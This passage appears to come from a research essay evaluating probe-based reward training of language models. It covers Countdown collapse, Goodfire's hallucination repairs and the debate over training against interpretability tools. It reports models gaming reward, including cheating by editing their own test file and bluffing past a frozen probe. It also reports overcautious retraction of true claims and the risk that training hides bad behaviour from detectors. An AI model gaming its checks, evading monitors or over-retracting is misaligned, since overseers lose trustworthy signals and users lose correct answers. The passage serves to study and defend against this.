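Before training on the probe's score, the difference between the probe's direction and the random one ranged from −0.07 to +0.02, which Yeung and Ramaswamy treat as no effect. After training, it was +0.083 at α = 1.0. They also tried a second direction, from a probe fitted at words such as "verified" and "got it". This direction was related to correctness but almost at right angles to the one used as the reward, and on the collapsed model it did no better than a random direction at any strength. They conclude that training on the probe's score gave the direction used as the reward some control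 over the model's accuracy.

The numbers are too small to establish this. If each problem counts as one trial, the margin of error on the +0.083 is about 11 points. The change from +0.021 before training to +0.083 after it, at the same strength, has a margin of about 18 points. Most of the +0.083 comes from the random direction, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, while the probe's direction raised it by only 1.6 points. In the test of the second direction, on the same collapsed model, a random direction at the same strength gave an accuracy of 0.258, and the probe's direction would have had no advantage over that. At α = 2.0, the probe's direction did 5 points worse than the random one.

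The null result for the second direction isn't decisive either. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted that direction at one kind of token and added it at another, so it may have failed because it didn't suit the second kind of token.

If the effect is real, the direction gained influence during the same training that broke the link between the probe score and accuracy. Abstention training could do something similar by teaching a model to say "I don't know" whenever its activations lie on the "error" side of the probe. Steering along the probe's direction would then switch abstention on and off almost perfectly, whether the probe was always right or no better than chance, as in the two models with 100% probe-measured abstention at the start. A strong steering effect shows that the model acts on the signal, but gold labels are needed to show whether acting on it avoids errors.

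### When a probe is right on every error

A probe sometimes recovers the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. This does not prove that the model has the information internally but loses it before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's final activations R equal Z. The model gives label 0 a score of 0 and label 1 a score of Z − 2, then outputs the label with the higher score.

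| Correct label | Score for label 0 | Score for label 1 | Model's output | Probe reading R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |

The model is wrong half the time, and the probe is right in all of those cases. But the output scores still contain the information that the probe reads, since a score of −1 for label 1 always means that the correct label is 1. The model fails because choosing the highest score ignores the difference between −1 and −2.

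More generally, let S be the output scores and Ẑ the label that the model chooses. The uncertainty H that remains about Z can only stay the same or grow at each step:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

In the example, the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. Comparing a probe with the model's answers measures the whole gap between R and Ẑ. To find out whether information is missing from the scores, the researcher has to fit a second classifier to the scores and compare it with the probe on the same new questions.

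Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison on the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. On 193 questions that the model got wrong, the classifier using activations was right 14.0% of the time, and the classifier using output scores was right 18.1% of the time. The classifiers' average log loss, which penalizes giving the correct answer a low probability, did not differ detectably. Choosing at random among the six tasks listed in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither classifier had learned much that applied to these errors. Each had only 20 training examples per possible answer, and the test prompts used new wording. The result does not support the idea that the output loses information, but it does not rule that idea out.

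For a correctness probe, Z is whether the model's answer is right, and the scores include the probabilities of the answer, its alternatives and "I don't know". In Kumaran and colleagues' study, the correctness probe on Gemma had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.63 for the rescaled probability of the chosen answer. This result is therefore no evidence that the activations held more information about correctness than the output did. Cheang and colleagues' probe outperformed the answer's probability on associated hallucinations, but that probability is only one of the output scores, and a classifier trained on all of them might have narrowed the gap.

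The comparison also helps show what abstention training has changed. If the output scores predict correctness as well as the probe does, the information already reaches the output, and only the rule for when to decline needs to improve. If the probe predicts correctness much better, training might help by making the output scores reflect more of that information. The model could then get better at declining the questions it would answer wrongly, even if the probe's AUROC did not change.

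## How do the tests combine, and how does a reported success fare under them?

A rise in probe-measured abstention can have several causes, and each test rules out only some of them. The table shows how each cause would usually affect the results. As before, a probe "holds" if its AUROC stays close to the baseline. The last column covers a new domain where the suspected cue, such as a subject's fame, doesn't predict which questions the model gets right.

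| Cause of the rise | Frozen probe's AUROC on gold labels | Refitted probe's AUROC | Discrimination at equal coverage | Discrimination in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | Holds | Holds | Rises | Rises |
| More caution | Holds | Holds | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Frozen probe left behind by drift | Falls | Holds | Any result | Any result |
| Probe exploited in training | Falls, or holds while the scores shift | Usually holds | Unchanged or falls | Unchanged or falls |
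| Proxy from the start | Holds | Holds | Can rise | Near chance |

Some pairs of causes look the same in one or more of these tests:

| Pair | Tests that may not separate them | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination and more caution | Both probes | Equal coverage |
| Better discrimination and a proxy | Both probes, equal coverage | New domain |
| More caution and a proxy | Both probes, sometimes equal coverage | New domain |
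| Drift and an exploited probe | All four | An unused probe, and the frozen probe applied to the initial model |

To separate drift from exploitation, the researcher can feed the trained model's answers to the initial model, whose encoding can't have drifted, and apply the frozen probe there. If the probe ranks the answers well on the initial model but not on the trained one, the encoding has changed. If it fails on both, the trained model probably writes answers that mislead the probe. This test works only for a probe that reads the answer. If training backpropagated through the probe, the researcher also needs the comparison with an unused probe.

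Both probes can also fail when the information remains in a non-linear form, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. For example, two features might have the same sign when an answer is right and opposite signs when it is wrong. No weighted sum of the two would predict correctness, but their product would. A quadratic probe can use such products, so it would succeed where a refitted linear probe fails.

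A frozen probe's AUROC can stay high even when the model's behaviour has collapsed. In the logic task that Bottman and Oblomkov used, the model should decline questions whose answers can't be derived. Their frozen probe predicted whether an answer was derivable, not whether the model was right. In ten runs where the model ended up bluffing, the probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. But the probe classifies any score above zero as derivable, and its average score on underivable questions in those runs was between +2 and +13. In the runs that ended honestly, that average was between −9 and −18.

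*Drop the Act* (2026) relies on the same measure. It used a probe in training to reduce theatrical reasoning, in which a model keeps deliberating in writing after settling on an answer. The frozen probe had an AUROC of 1.000 throughout training, and the paper takes this as a sign that the model changed its behaviour instead of evading the probe. The AUROC is good evidence that the probe's ranking was preserved, but all the scores could have shifted in one direction without changing it, so the result also needs a measure of behaviour that doesn't come from the probe.

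The proxy row needs a baseline too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that reasoning length, answer form and problem difficulty all predict correctness. Its probe outperformed a baseline built from the text, so the probe probably detected more than these features.

### Checking a training run as it happens

Some of this evidence has to be set up before training starts:

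1. Reserve two sets of gold questions, one for use during training and one that stays untouched until the end.
2. Fit two probes on different graded questions. Use one in training and set the other aside.
3. Record the initial model's forced accuracy, hit rate, false-alarm rate and scores from both probes.
4. At each checkpoint, plot the mean probe score and the gold accuracy of the same forced answers, together with coverage.
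5. Stop if the gap between them exceeds a limit chosen in advance.
6. After training, run the four tests on the untouched questions.

If a probe will supply the reward, the researcher should also check how much its scores vary across the model's own outputs. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trained a model to generate useful practice tasks, found that an accurate probe can give nearly the same reward to everything the model currently writes, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from.

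The plot should include gold accuracy even when the aim is calibration, because a model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports near-zero accuracy for models rewarded only on the log loss or Brier score of their stated confidence.

Let s be the mean probe score and a the gold accuracy, with a subscript for the training step. The gap at step t is

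gap = (s_t − s_0) − (a_t − a_0).

If the probe score rises from 0.60 to 0.75 while accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, the gap between the two increases is 0.13. Subtracting the starting values prevents a probe that starts out overconfident from triggering the rule before training has had any effect.

The limit has to be larger than the noise. If every checkpoint uses 400 gold questions and one answer in ten changes by chance, accuracy can easily move by 3 points. A limit of 0.10, or 10 points, would be well above that. It would have stopped run A of the Countdown experiment at step 30, when the checker's figure was 0.525. By the end of the run, that figure was 0.321. Most of run B's fall came in the first 20 steps, so checkpoints should be frequent at the start.

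A gap can also close again. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used a version of Countdown in which the model could cheat by editing its own test file. With the paper's own training method, cheating rose around step 30 and soon fell back almost to zero. A sensible rule is therefore to pause at the limit, grade a larger sample, and resume only if the gap is noise or a short continuation closes it. The researcher shouldn't raise the limit after seeing the plot.

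The gap alone is not enough, because a model can keep its forced accuracy while declining more of the questions it would get right. The hit rate and false-alarm rate should therefore also be measured during training. The probe's ranking can also deteriorate while its mean score stays the same, so AUROC should be computed at some checkpoints.

### A reported success

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT extensively on probe rewards and report a large improvement, which makes their hallucination experiments a useful case. The probes judged factual claims and repairs to them, not abstention, and the prompts asked for long answers full of facts.

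One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If that probability reaches 0.7, the model has to maintain, correct or retract the claim in response to a separate prompt. Two reward probes score its corrections and retractions. During training, all four probes ran on a fixed copy of the original model.

The fixed copy also judged whether each repair was readable and specific. An unreadable repair earned a reward of −0.2 and a vague one earned 0. For all other repairs, the reward came from the probe, with retractions earning less than equally good corrections. An adjustable penalty on retractions steered the model towards three corrections for every two retractions.

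The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts. To reach it, the system generated 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim, took the most common type, and used a reward probe to choose the best candidate of that type. It then inserted the repair into the answer, and the model continued from there. The averages over three random seeds show where the fall came from:

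| Setting | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| The same, after counting the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13% |

The 35% comes from the text that follows a repair. A model that has just corrected a mistake makes fewer false claims later in the answer. The last row subtracts successfully repaired claims and adds true claims that the model wrongly changed.

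Only the 10% describes what the model does without probes monitoring its output. Much of the rest doesn't require reinforcement learning. In their summary for Goodfire, the company that did the work, Prasad and colleagues say that inserting the untrained model's repairs produced a fall of 24.9% through the text that followed. With one candidate repair per claim, figures in the paper's appendix imply a total fall of about 31% for the untrained model and 57% for the trained one, so training added about 26 points, which is still a large effect.

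### More retractions or better judgement?

The appendix contains no d′ or AUROC for the model's decisions, but it does record what the model did with flagged claims during training. These figures are also averages over three seeds, with one candidate repair per claim and no repairs inserted into the answer:

| Training step | False claims corrected | False claims properly retracted | True claims left alone |
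|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

At step 60, the model corrected or retracted 53% of the false claims, about the same as at the end. But nearly all of these were retractions, where the model has to identify and withdraw a false claim without having to know the right answer. Corrections had become slightly rarer. The combined success rate alone doesn't show that the model had mostly become more willing to back down. The later rise in corrections to 17% is better evidence of improvement, because a model can't produce the right answer just by being more cautious.

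The last column is less encouraging, because the original model maintained 37% of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged, while the trained model maintained none. Whether the trained model changes a flagged claim therefore no longer separates true claims from false ones. The reward is a likely reason, since maintaining a claim earned nothing and any readable, specific repair earned at least a little. After training, the classification probe alone determined which claims the model doubted. This did limited damage, because 88% of the probe's flags were right when repairs were not inserted, but it isn't evidence that the model had become better at judging its own knowledge.

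### How strong are the checks?

The best evidence that the model didn't simply exploit the reward probes comes from the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its grades show successful repairs rising from 17% to 52% of correctly flagged claims, whereas the Countdown checker recorded a collapse. The model's own false claims also fell by 10%, which is hard to explain as exploitation because the reward applied only to repairs, not to the original answers.

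The share of false claims fell from 27.6% to 24.9% after training. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less, and the comparison is close to one at equal coverage. However, the grader had a third category for claims it couldn't settle, which held 11.6% of claims in the probes' data. The results don't include the number of claims in that category after training, so the model may have replaced some false claims with claims that are harder to check.

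The same grader also labelled the data for the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are therefore consistent "by construction". They manually checked more than 500 examples, but report no rate of agreement. The trained model's answers contained 1.8 fewer false claims out of about 63, so a change in the grader's mistakes on 3 claims in 100 could account for the whole 10% reduction. The reward didn't apply to those claims, so there is no obvious reason for the mistakes to change that much. The repair results are more vulnerable to grader mistakes, because the reward did apply to repairs. A blind comparison of whole answers, which the trained model won 508 of 999 times, also used Gemini.

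Scores on ten standard benchmarks were mostly within a point of the original model's, and the largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. The MATH result is weak evidence because the original model scored only 23.3 in this evaluation, compared with a published 83.8, which suggests that the test failed to credit many correct answers for reasons such as formatting.

The frozen probes also still worked on the trained model's activations. At the same threshold, the detection probes found about 62% of false claims before training and 61% after it. Using the reward probes to select the best of 32 repairs gave a 55% success rate with either the original model's activations or the trained model's.

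This second result is weaker than it looks. On the original model, choosing among 32 repairs raised success from 17% to 31%, but on the trained model only from 52% to 55%. Selection added so little to the trained model's success that even a much poorer ranking could have produced nearly the same figure. The trained model's repairs may have become too similar for selection to matter, or the probes may have become worse at telling them apart. An AUROC for the reward probes on the trained model's repairs could distinguish these possibilities, but the paper doesn't report one, and its appendices on probes and results include no refitted probes.

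There is also no test in a new domain. The held-out prompts cover biography, medicine, law and citations, all of which were in the training data.

Goodfire also has a stake in the outcome. Its *Intentional design* presents using interpretability to control training as the company's long-term aim, and the company has clients for its interpretability work. This is a further reason to want another group to grade the outputs with a different grader. It doesn't make the results wrong, and the detailed appendix made most of the calculations above possible.

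Together, the results fit a mixture of better repairs, more readiness to retract and a large effect from inserting text. They make wholesale exploitation of the reward unlikely, but they don't show that the model has become better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't.

### Why did this run avoid the Countdown failure?

Both projects rewarded a model with probe scores and let no gradient pass through the probes, yet only the Countdown runs collapsed. Their designs differ in many ways:

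| | Countdown | Hallucination repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose activations gave the reward | Copy updated each round | Fixed copy of the original |
| Probe | Linear, one token | Attention-based, many tokens |
| Other parts of the reward | Small penalty for drifting from the starting model | Similar penalty, plus judges for readability and specificity |
| Size of the trained model | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
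| Length of training | 100 steps | 360 steps |
| Task | Write a correct equation | Repair a claim already flagged as doubtful |

Neither project changed these features one at a time, so none has been shown to be the cause. Prasad and colleagues emphasize the fixed copy and the constraints that keep the text natural. The fixed copy closes the activation route but leaves the text route open. The judges might block some misleading phrases, but they check form, not truth, so a fluent false correction could still pass.

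The task may matter more. A model can easily learn to earn a fair reward by retracting a doubtful claim, whereas a very small model can't easily get better at arithmetic. Training is more likely to produce honest behavior if that is the easier way to earn the reward. Rerunning the Countdown experiment with a fixed copy, and then with a larger model, would test both ideas.

Goodfire's summary goes further and claims that changing behaviour proved "far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't show that, because with the activation route closed, we would expect the trained model's representations to stay mostly readable whether or not they were easy to change.

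Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, provide a more direct comparison. They trained models not to cheat for reward. When gradients passed through the probe score, the cheating stopped but the original probe degraded badly, although a refitted linear probe still worked. The original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through it. In a harmfulness experiment, rewards from a fixed copy reduced harm more than continuously updated probes did, at the same level of usefulness. That comparison also changed the training method and the type of probe, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed copy.

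### Should anyone train on a model's internals?

Some AI safety writers think researchers shouldn't use these methods at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued this in "The Most Forbidden Technique" (2025). Longterm Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz* describes the essay as extending an OpenAI paper on monitoring models' written reasoning into a general rule not to optimize a model against the tools used to inspect it.

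The argument is that training against a detector selects for bad behaviour the detector misses. Training removes the kinds it catches and leaves the rest. Further training produces new bad behaviour, which is filtered the same way, and after many rounds the detector misses most of the problems that remain. The developer then has a model that looks safe and no good way to check. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

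Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with treating research on using model internals in training as off limits. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) points out that all training optimizes some imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that developers already accept this for a model's outputs. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected a test. He doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to be the final safety test that critics want to protect, and says he doesn't trust any existing lie detector for models.

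He argues that nobody knows how easily the methods break probes or whether other tools would still work, and that researchers should find out. He doesn't claim that the methods are safe. He expects training to exploit a probe less often when the model has an acceptable alternative, because training tends to follow the easiest path. He is more worried about methods that keep refitting the probe, because they might eventually make the property unreadable to any probe.

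In the discussion below the essay, critics replied that it is essential to keep one detector out of training. If developers train on outputs, they can still inspect the internals, but if they train on the internals and the bad behaviour seems to vanish, it may only have become hidden. One commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already proved it harmful, which would put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda thought the engineering effort would deter the leading companies from using such methods soon, but another commenter estimated that adding a probe to reinforcement learning would take a few days.

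*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a middle position, in which developers run their safety evaluations on the version of a model from before such training and make that version as widely available as the new one.

The experiments so far partly support each side. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after training with continuously updated probes, which counts against Nanda's worry about refitting, though the harmfulness training lasted only 50 steps. Fel and colleagues also found that refitted linear probes worked in most of their settings, but they observed the failures critics had predicted, including information that survived only in a form no linear probe could read. Deliberate deception by a highly capable model could be harder to detect than anything in these tests.

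The critics' objection is weaker for correctness than for deception. A developer who suspects deception may have no outside record of what the model intended, so losing the internal detector could mean losing the only evidence. But the developer can check the year a model gives for Milne's birth against a reference book, no matter how badly training has damaged the probe.
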